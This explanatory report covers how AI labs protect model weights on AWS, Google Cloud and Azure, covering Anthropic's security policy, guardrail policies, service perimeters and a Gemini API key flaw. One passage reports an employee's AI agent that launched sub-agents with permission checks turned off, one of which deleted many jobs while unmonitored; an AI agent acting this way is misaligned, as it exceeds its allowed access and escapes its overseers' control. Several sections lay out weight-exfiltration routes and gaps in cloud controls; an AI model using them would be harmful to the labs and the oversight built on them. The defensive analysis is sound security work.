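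The wording favors the critic. Anthropic's report defines basic and sophisticated insiders in a footnote to the words "internal employees", which most people would not take to include Amazon or Google staff. But the definition also refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which is broader than access to the weights themselves. The second employee could not explain that wording and promised to push for a clearer version.

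Another participant cited AWS's Nitro System as a barrier to such a theft by a provider's team. Nitro is the hardware and software beneath AWS's virtual machines, and it gives AWS staff no way to log in and read a customer's data. NCC Group, an outside security firm, reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. This is good evidence that a curious or bribed technician with ordinary tools could not steal the weights. It is weaker evidence that they would be safe from the team the critic's case depended on, which would be well equipped and have physical possession of the machine and its employer's support.

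Anthropic's policy in 2025 required it to document how its models would meet the ASL-3 criteria even in a third party's environment with different safeguards. According to the report, Anthropic requires partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, role-based access, audit logs, penetration testing and approval for access to model deployments. Partners must also keep Anthropic's systems logically separate from others and guard against insider threats.

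These conditions should make it hard for one dishonest employee at a provider to act alone. They would help much less if the provider's leadership were behind the theft, because the provider runs the logs and approval systems meant to expose it. The report does not include evidence that would let outsiders check how well any partner meets the conditions.

By February 2026, Anthropic had not resolved the ambiguity. Its risk report still listed corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 should withstand and defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights.

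### The policy now in force

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026. In it, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic may change the specifics as long as the protection remains at least as strong, so the policy does not require it to keep any particular bandwidth limit.

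The larger change is in protection against state hackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required at least the ASL-4 standard, which included protection against theft by states, for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI development. Version 3.4 instead recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's level 4 once models reach certain capabilities, including the automation of AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone, because if it paused to meet the standard while less careful developers carried on, they might take the lead.

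The same recommendations call for controls on insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. They would also let companies under a credible shared safety regime stop treating one another as threats to their weights. If cloud providers joined such a regime, the agreement could remove the concern about their espionage teams without any change to the hardware.

Anthropic's second risk report, in August 2026, listed the same ten controls and again excluded sophisticated insiders and nation-states with novel attacks, according to a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bandwidth limit is one of them. The company also warned that its attack surface grows as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is at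 different stages of development.

The commentary also describes a monitoring failure on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee's AI agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No automated system was monitoring these agents, and Anthropic learned of them only through the damage. The missing records were of the agents' actions, not of network traffic, and there is no sign that weights left the cluster. But a slow theft of weights would do no visible damage, so Anthropic could not count on discovering it that way.

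Anthropic's policy, February risk report and security roadmap do not name the clouds on which it trains. The list of services that offer Claude does not identify them either, since a company can serve a model on a cloud where it did not train it. Outsiders therefore can't tell which provider's policies enforce the storage restrictions around unfinished models.

In 2025 Anthropic described bandwidth limits as a step toward networks with no outside connection, which it thought it might eventually need. By May 2026 it doubted that such isolation was feasible within one to two years. It still built prototypes, mainly to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and gave less attention to comparable physical security. In October it planned to run some of its model-serving systems in isolated environments in the near future. OpenAI announced a move to offline training the same month.

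Anthropic is also building its own data centers and renting more bare-metal machines. In its own buildings, it will no longer depend on a cloud provider's staff, but it will have to guard the hardware itself. In October 2026, it added data center physical security and platform security to the improvements it aims to mostly finish by July 1, 2027.

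## An AWS organization built around model weights, and what its policies can enforce

OpenAI has not explained how it divides its research environments among cloud accounts, so the easiest way to show how such a setup works is with an invented laboratory. This laboratory rents all its computing from AWS and divides its work among eight accounts in one organization.

### Eight accounts

The layout adapts AWS's *Dedicated accounts structure*, part of AWS's reference design for its customers. In that design, management, logs, the network and each application have their own accounts. AWS recommends basing application accounts on software services instead of teams, so that a company reorganization does not change the boundaries. The layout adds a weights account for an AI laboratory, with the model files handled like an application.

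| Account | What it holds | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Management | The organization itself, its guardrail policies and the bill | A few administrators, for rare changes |
| Log | Activity records from every account | Security staff, to read only |
| Network | Firewalls and the exits to the internet | Network engineers |
| Weights | Checkpoints, finished models and the keys that encrypt them | Training and serving programs; people only with temporary approval from a second person |
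| Training | The large clusters for frontier models | Engineers on the current runs |
| Research | Small experiments and untested code | All researchers |
| Serving | The machines that answer customers | Production engineers and the deployment software |
| Office | Internal websites, documents and business data | All staff |

The weights account runs no training jobs and has very few roles. Training programs save checkpoints to its buckets, and serving programs load released models from them. A researcher who wants to study a frontier model submits a job to the training account and gets the results back, so the research account never needs a copy of the weights.

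The management account should be almost empty. A guide on AWS re:Post, AWS's community site, warns against running any applications there, because the guardrail policies do not bind the account's users. The log account should keep its records in storage that nobody can alter. The research account resembles the sandbox accounts in AWS's *Basic organization*, which are disconnected from everything else.

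A real laboratory would probably add two more accounts from AWS's design, one for security monitoring tools and one for shared services such as the staff directory. It might also give each sensitive project its own training account, to create the compartments that RAND recommends for algorithmic insights. AWS allows ten accounts per organization by default and can raise the limit to 50,000.

An AWS organization groups accounts into folders called organizational units, and a guardrail policy attached to a folder applies to every account inside it. In the example, a folder called Frontier holds the weights, training and serving accounts. A second folder holds the research and office accounts, and the log and network accounts are in folders of their own. If a policy at any level blocks an action, an administrator in an account below it cannot allow that action, even with full rights in the account.

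### A separate organization for the weights

A more cautious laboratory could put the weights in a second organization with its own management account, so that the first organization's administrators could not loosen the policies around the weights. This helps only if different people run the two organizations, because one person with both logins could still loosen those policies.

AWS's *Multiple organizations* advises most customers to have one production organization and another for testing changes. Spreading production over several organizations takes extra work because administrators have to keep the rules consistent across them. AWS makes an exception for governments and defense companies that handle classified data. Anyone with the right permissions at the top of an organization can see its account names, bills and activity logs, which some customers cannot accept. An AI laboratory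 may have similar concerns, because the bill for a training account reveals roughly how large a run is.

Moving the whole Frontier folder to a separate organization is cleaner than moving only the weights. Training, weights and serving would then share one organization, while research and office stay in the other. If only the weights moved, every checkpoint would cross between organizations, so the weights buckets would need to allow constant access from an outside account. Rules that allow access only from within the organization would then need a permanent exception for the most heavily used route. The main drawback of moving the whole folder is that the two organizations can no longer share some kinds of reserved accelerators.

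A separate account is the sensible start for a laboratory with few administrators, because two badly run organizations are worse than one well-run organization. A laboratory that wants to withstand a rogue or compromised top administrator has good reason to set up a second organization, since no guardrail policy in the first can give that protection.

### Sharing accelerators between accounts

Separate accounts would be expensive if each one had to reserve its own accelerators. AWS sells GPU time in advance as Capacity Blocks, which are prepaid reservations lasting from days to months. *Amazon EC2 capacity blocks for ML can be shared across multiple accounts* (AWS, 2026) announced that the account that buys a block can now share it with other accounts.

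Suppose the training account reserves a block for two weeks but finishes its run in four days. The research account can start its own machines in the block for the remaining ten days. Those machines run in the research account's virtual network and under its roles, so neither side gains any permission in the other's account. According to AWS's *Share Capacity Blocks*, the training account cannot change the researchers' machines, and the researchers cannot see or change the training machines. The training account can see which accounts are using the block and how many machines each is running. It pays for the block, while the research account pays only operating system charges.

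An account that shares its block risks losing access to the chips. Machines start on a first-come, first-served basis, even for the account that owns the block. If researchers start their machines first, those machines occupy the capacity until the researchers shut them down or until 30 minutes before the block expires. The owner can stop sharing, but this only prevents new launches. A careless or hostile research account could therefore delay an important training run, though it would gain no additional access to the weights. The training account can reduce this risk by sharing the block only after its own machines are running, and only with named accounts instead of the whole organization.

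An account can share Capacity Blocks only with other accounts in its organization, and only after an administrator in the management account turns on AWS's organization-wide sharing. It cannot share blocks of UltraServers, a larger type of machine.

On-Demand Capacity Reservations are more flexible because the owner can also share them with accounts outside the organization (AWS, *Shared Capacity Reservations*), which would suit a laboratory with two organizations. AWS's *New Sharing and Targeting Capabilities for EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations* (2025) announced that sharing also works for reservations that place machines close together for fast communication. But sharing works only for machines on hardware that AWS may also use for other customers, so a laboratory that follows RAND's level 3 and pays for dedicated hardware cannot share these reservations.

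Engineers also have to check that machines and reservations are in the same availability zone, because the fast training network does not extend beyond a zone. AWS can give one zone different names in different accounts, but the zone's permanent ID is the same in every account.

### How AWS decides on a request

Up to four kinds of policy determine whether AWS lets a program read a file. Two of them can grant permission. An identity policy, attached to the program's role, lists what the role may do, and a resource policy, attached to the bucket that holds the file, lists who may use the bucket.

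The other two are guardrail policies, which only set limits. Both apply to an organization's member accounts, which are all its accounts except the management account. A service control policy (SCP) limits what identities in those accounts may do, wherever the resource is. A resource control policy (RCP) limits what anyone may do to resources in those accounts, wherever the caller is.

The request succeeds only if the RCPs, the SCPs and the ordinary policies all allow it, and an explicit denial in any of them blocks it. A laboratory can also set limits on an individual role or login session. AWS (2025) describes the full order in which it checks all of these.

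For the ordinary policies, the rule depends on whether the caller and the resource are in the same account:

```
Same account:       RCP and SCP and (identity policy or resource policy)
Different accounts: RCP and SCP and identity policy and resource policy
```

Within one account, a grant on either the role or the bucket is usually enough. When a request crosses accounts, the caller's account must allow the role to make the request and the bucket's account must allow that role access, according to AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*. Only the SCPs on the caller's account and the RCPs on the bucket's account apply.

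This difference is the main reason to keep the weights account nearly empty. Suppose an engineer gives a training role permission to read every bucket, because listing the right ones is tedious. If the role is in the weights account, it can read all the weights, even though no bucket policy mentions it. If the role is in the training account, AWS denies it access to the weights until someone also adds the role to the weights bucket's policy. With separate accounts, exposing the weights this way takes two mistakes instead of one, and different people can control the two policies.

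The bucket policy can also be narrow. In AWS's example, a role from another account can create and edit files in a bucket but can't delete them or manage the bucket. A training role needs about the same rights.

Encryption keys follow a stricter rule, because a key's own policy must allow its use even within one account. If a laboratory encrypts its weights with a key it controls, anyone trying to read them must therefore pass another check. Similarly, a role's own policy must allow whoever takes on the role.

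SCPs and RCPs both allow everything by default. Customers cannot remove the default RCP, so RCPs restrict only what customers explicitly deny. Customers can replace the default SCP with a list of permitted actions, but removing it without a replacement blocks every action in the accounts below, and training runs there can no longer save checkpoints.

### Five requests

Suppose the laboratory has three guardrails. An organization-wide RCP blocks outsiders from accessing the laboratory's buckets. A second RCP, on the weights account, allows only callers from the weights, training and serving accounts. An organization-wide SCP prevents the laboratory's roles from using anyone else's buckets.

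| Request | SCP | RCP | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research role reads the weights bucket | Does not block it unless the laboratory adds a rule for this bucket | The weights account's RCP denies it | Stopped |
| An outsider reads the bucket through a careless bucket policy | Does not apply to outsiders | Both RCPs deny it | Stopped |
| A training role writes to an outsider's bucket | Denies it | Does not apply to the outsider's bucket | Stopped |
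| A management-account administrator reads the weights | Does not apply to the management account | Denies a direct read, but the administrator can remove the policy | Not reliably stopped |
| An AWS service reads the weights through a service-linked role | Does not apply | Does not apply | Neither guardrail stops it |

The research role's request would fail even without guardrails, because nobody has granted the role access. The RCP matters if someone later grants it, perhaps to help a colleague before a deadline. The organization-wide RCP would not block the request in that case, because it only keeps out outsiders and the research account is part of the organization. The narrower RCP does separate the laboratory's own environments, but it still lets in a researcher who can assume a role in the training account, because the request then comes from that account.

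An SCP governs only the organization's own identities, so it cannot keep strangers out of a bucket that an engineer accidentally opens to the public. AWS (2024) introduced RCPs for this problem, and its launch example banned outsiders from reading the organization's buckets. Before that, every bucket needed the right condition in its own policy. The monitoring company Datadog found that most companies still apply such limits to individual resources, which leaves a gap whenever someone creates a bucket and forgets the condition.

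A thief could get around Anthropic's bandwidth limits by writing the weights to a bucket in an outside AWS account. Both accounts must permit a cross-account write. The thief can grant permission on the bucket, and the training role already has permission if it may write to any bucket. An SCP blocks these writes, and Anthropic's rule against writing weights outside its perimeter presumably works in a similar way on AWS.

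But the SCP restricts only the training role, so an intruder on the training machine could avoid it by using credentials from their own AWS account. If they then wrote to a bucket outside the laboratory's organization, none of its SCPs or RCPs would apply, because both the identity and the bucket would be external. Stopping this requires a network control, such as a policy on the private endpoint that refuses unknown identities.

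An administrator who reads the weights directly from the management account is subject to the weights account's RCP, because RCPs protect member accounts from callers everywhere. But the administrator can detach that policy, or enter the weights account through an administrator role, which AWS creates by default in each account that an organization sets up. AWS suggests restricting people in the management account through their own identity policies, but a full administrator can usually rewrite those too, so protecting these few logins is a separate task.

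AWS defines service-linked roles so that its services can work in a customer's account, and the customer cannot limit these roles with guardrails. An intruder can't normally use such a role directly and would have to get the service to do something harmful with it. The laboratory should use as few services as possible in the weights account and check what each service's role can read. It can also use an SCP to stop ordinary roles from creating new service-linked roles.

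### Testing who is calling, for what and from where

The guardrails compare details of each request with conditions in the policy. AWS calls a set of such rules a data perimeter. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* describes the aim as letting only trusted identities use trusted resources, and only from expected networks.

| What the policy checks | Main conditions | Where to put it |
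|---|---|---|
| The caller belongs to the organization | `aws:PrincipalOrgID` | RCP |
| The resource belongs to the organization | `aws:ResourceOrgID` | SCP |
| The request comes through the organization's networks | `aws:VpceOrgID`, `aws:SourceVpc`, `aws:SourceIp` | SCP for its own identities, RCP for its own resources |

The first RCP in the example needs only one statement. This version adapts a policy from the cloud blog One Cloud Please, with a placeholder for the organization's ID:

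```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "KeepOutsidersOut",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": ["s3:*", "kms:*"],
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {
        "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-exampleorgid"
      },
      "BoolIfExists": {
        "aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

`Effect` makes this a denial, and `Principal` applies it to every caller. `Action` covers everything a caller can do with storage buckets (`s3`) and encryption keys (`kms`). `Resource` extends it to all the buckets and keys in the accounts the policy is attached to.

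The policy denies a request only when the caller is outside the organization and is not an AWS service. Anonymous callers have no organization ID, but the `IfExists` suffixes make both conditions true when the information is missing, so the policy denies them too.

The exception for AWS services is necessary because some of them make requests under their own identities. CloudTrail, the AWS service that records activity, does this when it delivers logs to a customer's bucket. But an outsider could set up an AWS service in their own account and direct it at the laboratory's bucket, and this RCP would not block the request if the bucket's policy admits that service. A second statement can block such requests by checking `aws:SourceOrgID`, which identifies the organization for which the service is acting.

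To turn this into the stricter RCP for the weights account, the laboratory replaces the organization condition with `aws:PrincipalAccount` and lists the numbers of the weights, training and serving accounts. It could instead name the Frontier folder with `aws:PrincipalOrgPaths`, but that would automatically admit any account that someone later moves there. The list is safer for weights because adding an account requires a deliberate change to the policy.

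A condition that refers to a folder should include the organization's ID along with the folder's. AWS guarantees that an organization's ID is globally unique, but another customer's folder could have the same ID as the laboratory's. AWS also warns against wildcards in the conditions for organizations and accounts, since a pattern that matches too much could give outsiders access.

Anthropic describes a rule on approved network locations, and network conditions are one way to implement it. They can restrict the weights bucket to requests made through the laboratory's private endpoints.

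Administrators previously had to list every network or endpoint in the policy and update the list whenever one changed. AWS (2025) added conditions that match any endpoint belonging to a given account, folder or organization. For the weights bucket, the best choice is `aws:VpceAccount` set to the training and serving accounts, because the organization-wide condition would also allow requests from the office network.

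The new conditions work with only some services, and AWS warns that using them with others can produce unintended results. The older `aws:SourceVpc` condition works with more services. Network rules also need exceptions for calls that one AWS service makes to another on a user's behalf, because those calls come from AWS's own network. A thief who controls a training machine can still pass every network check, because the requests come from an allowed network.

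### Administrators and services outside the guardrails

The exemption for the management account covers its resources as well as its users. RCPs don't protect a bucket there, so nobody should store weights in it, even temporarily. The guardrails do apply to the root user of each member account, the login that comes with the account and otherwise has full access to it. They also apply to delegated administrators, the member accounts that run some organization-wide services on behalf of the management account.

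According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, turning off SCPs for an organization detaches all of them. Turning them back on restores only the default policy, which allows everything, and administrators have to reattach the rest by hand. A laboratory should keep a copy of its policies and a record of where each one is attached, and should treat any attempt to turn SCPs off as an emergency.

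An organization's policies also stop applying to an account that leaves it. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* shows an SCP that AWS applies for some customers, which prevents accounts from leaving, closing or accepting invitations from other organizations. The weights account needs the same rule, because otherwise its own administrator could remove it from the organization and the other SCPs would no longer apply.

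RCPs do not yet cover every service. They covered five when AWS launched them in November 2024, and the security company Native's *AWS RCP Support by Service* counted 44 in August 2026. By October, AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* listed 62, including those for storage buckets, encryption keys, stored passwords and container image registries.

Some of the services that RCPs do not cover are important for training. These include virtual machine disks and their snapshots, AWS's shared file systems, EFS and FSx, and its managed machine learning service, SageMaker. Training clusters often keep recent checkpoints on a shared file system for speed, so a full set of weights may be stored where the RCP on the weights account has no effect.

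A laboratory has to protect these copies in other ways. It can use an SCP to stop its own roles from sharing snapshots with outsiders. Some services let it attach a resource policy to each resource, such as a file system, but someone then has to check that every new resource has one. AWS's declarative policies fix a service's settings across the organization, and one of them can prevent accounts from making machine images public. The simplest protection is to delete checkpoints from the cluster once the weights account has a copy.

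RCPs also have no effect on encryption keys that AWS manages for the customer. The laboratory cannot change who may use those keys either, so it should encrypt its weights with a key that it manages itself.

### Size limits and exceptions

In May, AWS (2026) doubled the maximum length of an SCP to 10,240 characters and the number that can be attached at each level to ten. An account can now have about 100,000 characters of SCPs attached directly to it, four times as many as before, and policies on the folders above do not count toward that limit. RCPs are still limited to 5,120 characters each and five per level. One of the five is the default policy, so the other four can hold about 20,000 characters.

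A laboratory with eight accounts is unlikely to reach the policy size limit. An account number takes up about 15 characters in a list, so one RCP could name some 300 partners. If a policy is close to the limit, the more likely cause is a long list of exceptions, which deserves attention regardless of the limit.

Exceptions build up because each one solves a real problem. For example, one of AWS's own SCPs, written for customers of its new managed setup, is meant to block the use of a particular region. Its list of exempt actions and services has more than 100 entries, because many AWS services run partly from that region and would otherwise stop working. A reviewer would struggle to notice an entry that didn't belong on the list.

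Other exceptions depend on tags. Tenable's *From Brittle to Scalable* discusses a sample network policy from AWS that exempts partner accounts and any service role tagged `network-perimeter-exception`. Administrators can therefore exempt a role without editing the policy, but so can anyone else who can tag a role. The laboratory needs another SCP that limits who may set this tag, and should regularly search for roles that have it.

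AWS's *Resource control policy examples* also warns that an overly strict policy can block AWS services if it lacks the right exceptions. In a training account, this could make a checkpoint fail in the middle of an expensive run. AWS advises trying each policy on a test account, checking the logs for denied requests, and then extending the policy gradually. A laboratory can do this between runs and keep a test organization for changes that affect the whole organization at once.

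Since September 2025, SCPs have supported the full language of ordinary AWS policies, so they can allow an action only for certain resources or under certain conditions (AWS, 2025). For a weights account that uses only a handful of services, a short list of what is allowed is easier to review than a growing list of what is denied.

### Traffic that AWS never checks

AWS evaluates these policies only when a program sends a request to an AWS service, and much of what happens in a training cluster involves no such request. For example, one machine can copy files to another over the ordinary network, or read its memory over the high-speed network, without AWS checking any SCP or RCP.

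The guardrails also won't prevent theft over the internet. A job that has already loaded the weights can send them to a web server outside AWS. The guardrails may have correctly allowed every earlier step, because the job was authorized to read the checkpoint.

Guardrails can still protect the settings that determine where traffic goes. An SCP can stop roles in the training account from adding a route or giving a machine a public address. A declarative policy can block access through internet gateways, which connect an AWS virtual network directly to the internet. The training cluster then has to send its traffic through the network account, where the laboratory can filter it and limit its speed.

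## Google Cloud projects, private endpoints and service perimeters

A training cluster with no route to the internet still has to save its checkpoints, so it usually reaches the provider's storage through a private endpoint. But the storage service uses the same addresses for all customers' buckets, so with default settings on AWS and Google Cloud, the cluster can reach an attacker's buckets through that endpoint as well as the laboratory's.

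### One upload from a training machine

Suppose the invented laboratory also trains models on Google Cloud. An intruder has taken over a machine in the training project and wants to copy a checkpoint to a bucket in their own project.

The machine looks up the address of Google's storage service and gets the private endpoint's address, as it does for every checkpoint. The firewall allows the connection because checkpoints go to the same address. The destination bucket's name is inside the encrypted request, so an ordinary firewall cannot distinguish this upload from a normal save.

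The storage service then checks permissions. The intruder can pass this check by sending credentials from their own project that already have access to the bucket, or by giving the training machine's service account permission to write there. On AWS, the laboratory's account would also have to allow the machine's write, but on Google Cloud a grant on the bucket is normally enough. Google Cloud's principal access boundary policies can limit which resources the laboratory's identities may use, but they don't affect the intruder's own credentials.

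The upload succeeds, and the intruder can download the weights from anywhere. Any audit record of the write goes to the project that owns the bucket, so it appears in the intruder's logs, not the laboratory's.

### The same upload with a perimeter

Google's VPC Service Controls let an administrator group projects into a service perimeter and list the Google services to protect. Projects inside the perimeter can exchange data through those services, subject to the usual permissions, but calls that cross the perimeter fail by default.

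If the laboratory puts its training and weights projects in one perimeter that protects storage, the intruder's upload fails because the request comes from a network inside the perimeter and the bucket belongs to a project outside it. The upload fails whatever credentials the intruder uses and whatever permissions they have set on the bucket.

According to Google Cloud, the perimeter also blocks direct copies between a bucket inside it and a bucket outside it. The cluster's egress filter cannot inspect these copies. The perimeter blocks requests from outside even if they use a stolen credential or target a bucket that an engineer has accidentally made public.

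### Rules, bridges and dry runs

Most laboratories need some exceptions. An ingress rule lets a caller outside the perimeter use resources inside it, and an egress rule lets a caller inside use resources outside. This egress rule lets one service account download training data from another project:

```yaml
- egressFrom:
    identities:
    - serviceAccount:loader@training-example.iam.gserviceaccount.com
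  egressTo:
    operations:
    - serviceName: storage.googleapis.com
      methodSelectors:
      - method: google.storage.objects.get
    resources:
    - projects/123456789012
```

`methodSelectors` limits the rule to reading files. The last line identifies the project that holds the data. The rule applies to a whole project, so a similar rule that allowed writes to a partner's project would cover every bucket in it.

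If the two projects are in different perimeters, the caller's perimeter needs an egress rule and the other needs an ingress rule. A perimeter bridge is quicker to set up, but it works in both directions and gives each side equal access. If a laboratory bridges its research and weights projects so that one evaluation job can read a checkpoint, the perimeters no longer separate any other research job from the weights, and only permissions protect the weights from those jobs. The security company Native contrasts this broad access with ingress and egress rules, which can each grant a single narrow exception. These rules take more work than a bridge, but they are worth it for weights because they can keep access narrow.

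Staff need an access level to use Google Cloud's web console on resources inside a perimeter. The access level admits requests based on details such as the user, the device or the internet address. A laboratory can instead connect its office to a virtual network inside the perimeter, but this makes access easier both for staff and for an intruder who has taken over an office computer through phishing.

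A mistake in a perimeter can interrupt a training run. Google's dry-run mode logs the calls that a perimeter would block without blocking them, so administrators can look for problems first. According to Native, the logs can reveal, for example, that Cloud Build, a service for building software, runs its worker machines outside the perimeter by default, and that Cloud Composer, which schedules data-processing jobs, loses access to the main public library of Python packages.

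For a training cluster, the dry run should include recovery from a crash and delivery of a finished model, because these may need access that routine work does not. The laboratory should also set a date for enforcement, since a perimeter in dry-run mode protects nothing.

### What a perimeter does not cover

Perimeters control calls to Google's managed services. Like AWS's guardrails, they do not stop an intruder from sending the checkpoint to an outside web server. The intruder could probably also reach their original Google bucket through an outside proxy, because Google would then receive the request from an ordinary internet address. The laboratory still needs a firewall that blocks both routes.

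Shared file systems are another gap in the perimeter. For NetApp Volumes, a Google Cloud shared storage service, the perimeter controls calls that create or manage a volume. It does not cover file reads and writes over the standard file-sharing protocols, according to Google Cloud's *Supported products and limitations*. Operators who keep recent checkpoints on such a volume have to protect them with network rules and file permissions.

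Databases can have the same gap. For AlloyDB, a managed database, the perimeter protects the administrative interface but not direct connections to the database's network address. A laboratory is unlikely to keep weights in a database, but it might keep experiment records there, and those can reveal algorithmic insights.

Perimeters do not support every Google service. Google recommends using unsupported services in a project outside the perimeter, which gives the laboratory another environment to secure. The laboratory can keep jobs inside the perimeter from calling unsupported services by sending the jobs' traffic through Google's restricted VIP, a set of private addresses that lead only to supported services.

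Administrators also have to protect every service a job depends on. For AI Platform Training, an older service, Google lists six: the training service, storage, messaging, Kubernetes, container images and logging. If they protect only the training service, the perimeter does not cover the buckets that hold the checkpoints.

Some tools need connections that a weights project should not have. Workload Manager, which deploys business software, requires build machines with internet access to download its configuration. Jobs inside any perimeter can also read more than 30 of Google's own software repositories. These repositories are read-only, so jobs cannot upload weights to them, but a laboratory that wants to approve all its software cannot rely on the perimeter to block downloads from them.

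Google also warns that some metadata, such as bucket names, may cross a perimeter without a check. Bucket names should therefore not reveal anything about an unreleased model.

### Private endpoints on AWS and Azure

| | Google Cloud | AWS | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a private endpoint for storage leads by default | Every bucket in the service | Every bucket in the region | One storage account |
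| What limits the destination | A service perimeter | An endpoint policy | The endpoint itself |
| What directs traffic to the endpoint | Name resolution | A route or name resolution, depending on the type of endpoint | Name resolution |
| The public route to storage | Closed by default once a perimeter protects the storage | Open until a bucket policy or an RCP blocks it | Open until someone turns it off or restricts it |

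On AWS, the owner of a private endpoint can attach an endpoint policy, which limits the requests that pass through it. The default policy allows everything. A stricter one for storage could look like this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject", "s3:ListBucket"],
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
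      "StringEquals": {
        "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-exampleorgid",
        "aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-exampleorgid"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

A request must meet both conditions. The first blocks an intruder who uses credentials from their own AWS account, which the laboratory's SCPs cannot do. The second blocks uploads to an outsider's bucket, even with the laboratory's credentials. An "Allow" in this policy does not grant access by itself, so each request still needs the usual permissions. For the training account, the laboratory could replace the second condition with one that accepts only buckets in the weights account.

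The strict version can break ordinary work because AWS's own buckets hold some files that customers need, including parts of the container images in its registry. The policy needs exceptions for these files.

An endpoint policy also has no effect on traffic that doesn't pass through the endpoint. The simplest type of endpoint for AWS storage, the gateway endpoint, works through an entry in a subnet's route table. If an engineer creates a subnet without that entry but with a route to the internet, its storage traffic bypasses the endpoint and the policy. The SCP that protects the training account's routes should cover its endpoints too.

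An Azure private endpoint leads to one storage account, so an intruder cannot upload data to a different account through it. But someone with enough control-plane rights could create a second private endpoint that leads to a storage account in their own tenant, then approve the connection from that tenant. Azure Policy, Microsoft's system for organization-wide rules, can block new endpoints that lead to another tenant.

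Name resolution is a common source of mistakes on Azure. Programs use a storage account's ordinary name, which a private DNS zone linked to the virtual network translates into the private address. If an engineer forgets to link the zone to a new network, the name resolves to the account's public address instead. The connection then fails if public access is off. If public access is on and the network has a route to the internet, the connection succeeds, so nobody may notice that the job is not using the private endpoint.

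A private endpoint leaves the public route open. A team may keep public access on while it moves jobs to the private route and forget to turn public access off afterward. Anyone with a leaked storage token could then use the account from outside the network.

Azure also has a network security perimeter, which groups storage accounts and other services much as Google's perimeter does. The Azure perimeter's rules do not apply to traffic through private endpoints, so it mainly controls access over public endpoints.

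### Dividing a laboratory into projects

In a Google Cloud organization, folders contain projects and pass permissions down to them. A role granted on a folder applies to every project inside it, and a project's owner cannot remove it from the project. The laboratory should therefore grant access to weights on individual projects or buckets, because a grant on a folder might also cover projects that someone adds later.

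Folders also pass down organization policies, Google's main guardrails, which restrict how people can configure resources. One policy prevents public access to buckets, and another limits sharing to identities from approved organizations. A third stops machines from getting external addresses, but machines that already have one keep it.

The invented laboratory could arrange its projects like this:

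| Folder | Projects | Perimeter | Main organization policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Training; checkpoints | One for both projects | No public buckets, no external addresses, approved services only |
| Release | Released models; serving | One for both projects | No public buckets, approved services only |
| Research | One for each team | One for the folder's projects | No public buckets, external addresses only by exception |
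| Prototypes | One for each prototype or API key | None | Limits on API keys and what they can call |

The training and checkpoint projects share a service perimeter because the training machines already hold the weights in memory and frequently save them. A perimeter between the two projects would add little protection, and a mistake in its rules could interrupt a run. Because the projects are separate, administrators of the training machines do not automatically control the stored weights.

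Released models need their own project because perimeter rules apply to whole projects. If they shared a project with unfinished checkpoints, a rule that let the serving machines read the released models would also cover the checkpoints, and only permissions would stop the machines from reading them. In this layout, one service account copies each finished model from Frontier to Release, which requires an egress rule on one perimeter and an ingress rule on the other.

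Google Cloud manages perimeters at the organization level by default, but a scoped policy can give other administrators control over the perimeters of a folder or project. The laboratory could let research administrators manage their own perimeter while a smaller group controls Frontier. Anyone who can edit a perimeter can open it, and a top-level administrator can usually give themselves permission to edit it.

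### Old API keys that gained access to Gemini

Turning on a new service in a project can change what existing credentials allow. This happened with Google API keys, short strings that programs send with their requests so that Google knows which project to bill. For years Google told developers that these keys were not secrets, and its Google Maps instructions included pasting a key into the code of a web page, where any visitor could copy it.

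The Gemini API, which lets programs use Google's Gemini models, accepted the same keys. In February 2026 Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, showed that enabling the API in a project also gave the project's existing unrestricted keys access to Gemini, without warning their owners. New keys were unrestricted by default, so a developer testing a prototype could turn a three-year-old map key into a Gemini credential. Anyone who copied the key could run up charges and read files that the project's users had uploaded to the service.

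Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

It is less certain how often attackers used such keys. The Hacker News reported one user's claim that a stolen key led to $82,314 in charges over two days, compared with the usual $180 a month, but said it was not known whether anyone had exploited the flaw. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) describes more complaints, including a developer's report of a $1 million bill. These reports come from the victims themselves, and attackers can steal keys in other ways.

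The flaw gave access to Gemini but not to the project's storage buckets, so it would not have exposed model weights stored there. It still matters to a laboratory because a key could gain access without anyone editing the key or its permissions. An organization policy that limits which services a project may use would make it harder to cause such a change by accident.

Google initially told Truffle Security that the behavior was intended, but reclassified the report as a bug in December 2025 after seeing examples from its own websites. On May 7, 2026, it began blocking long-unused unrestricted keys. On June 19, it stopped accepting any unrestricted keys for Gemini, which closed the route Leon had found.

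Google is replacing the old standard keys with authorization keys. Each authorization key belongs to a service account, so administrators can control the key's permissions more precisely, and by default it works only with Gemini. Google's usage figures for service accounts don't include requests made with these keys, so an administrator who relies on those figures could mistake an active account for an unused one.

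Google planned to reject all standard keys for Gemini in September 2026, but does not appear to have confirmed that it did so on time. The best later evidence is *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a guide by the security company Abbi Labs, updated on November 29. If Gemini calls have started failing, the guide advises developers to restrict their key or create a new one. Restricting a standard key would not help if Gemini now rejected all of them. This suggests that Google may have missed the deadline, though the guide could be out of date.

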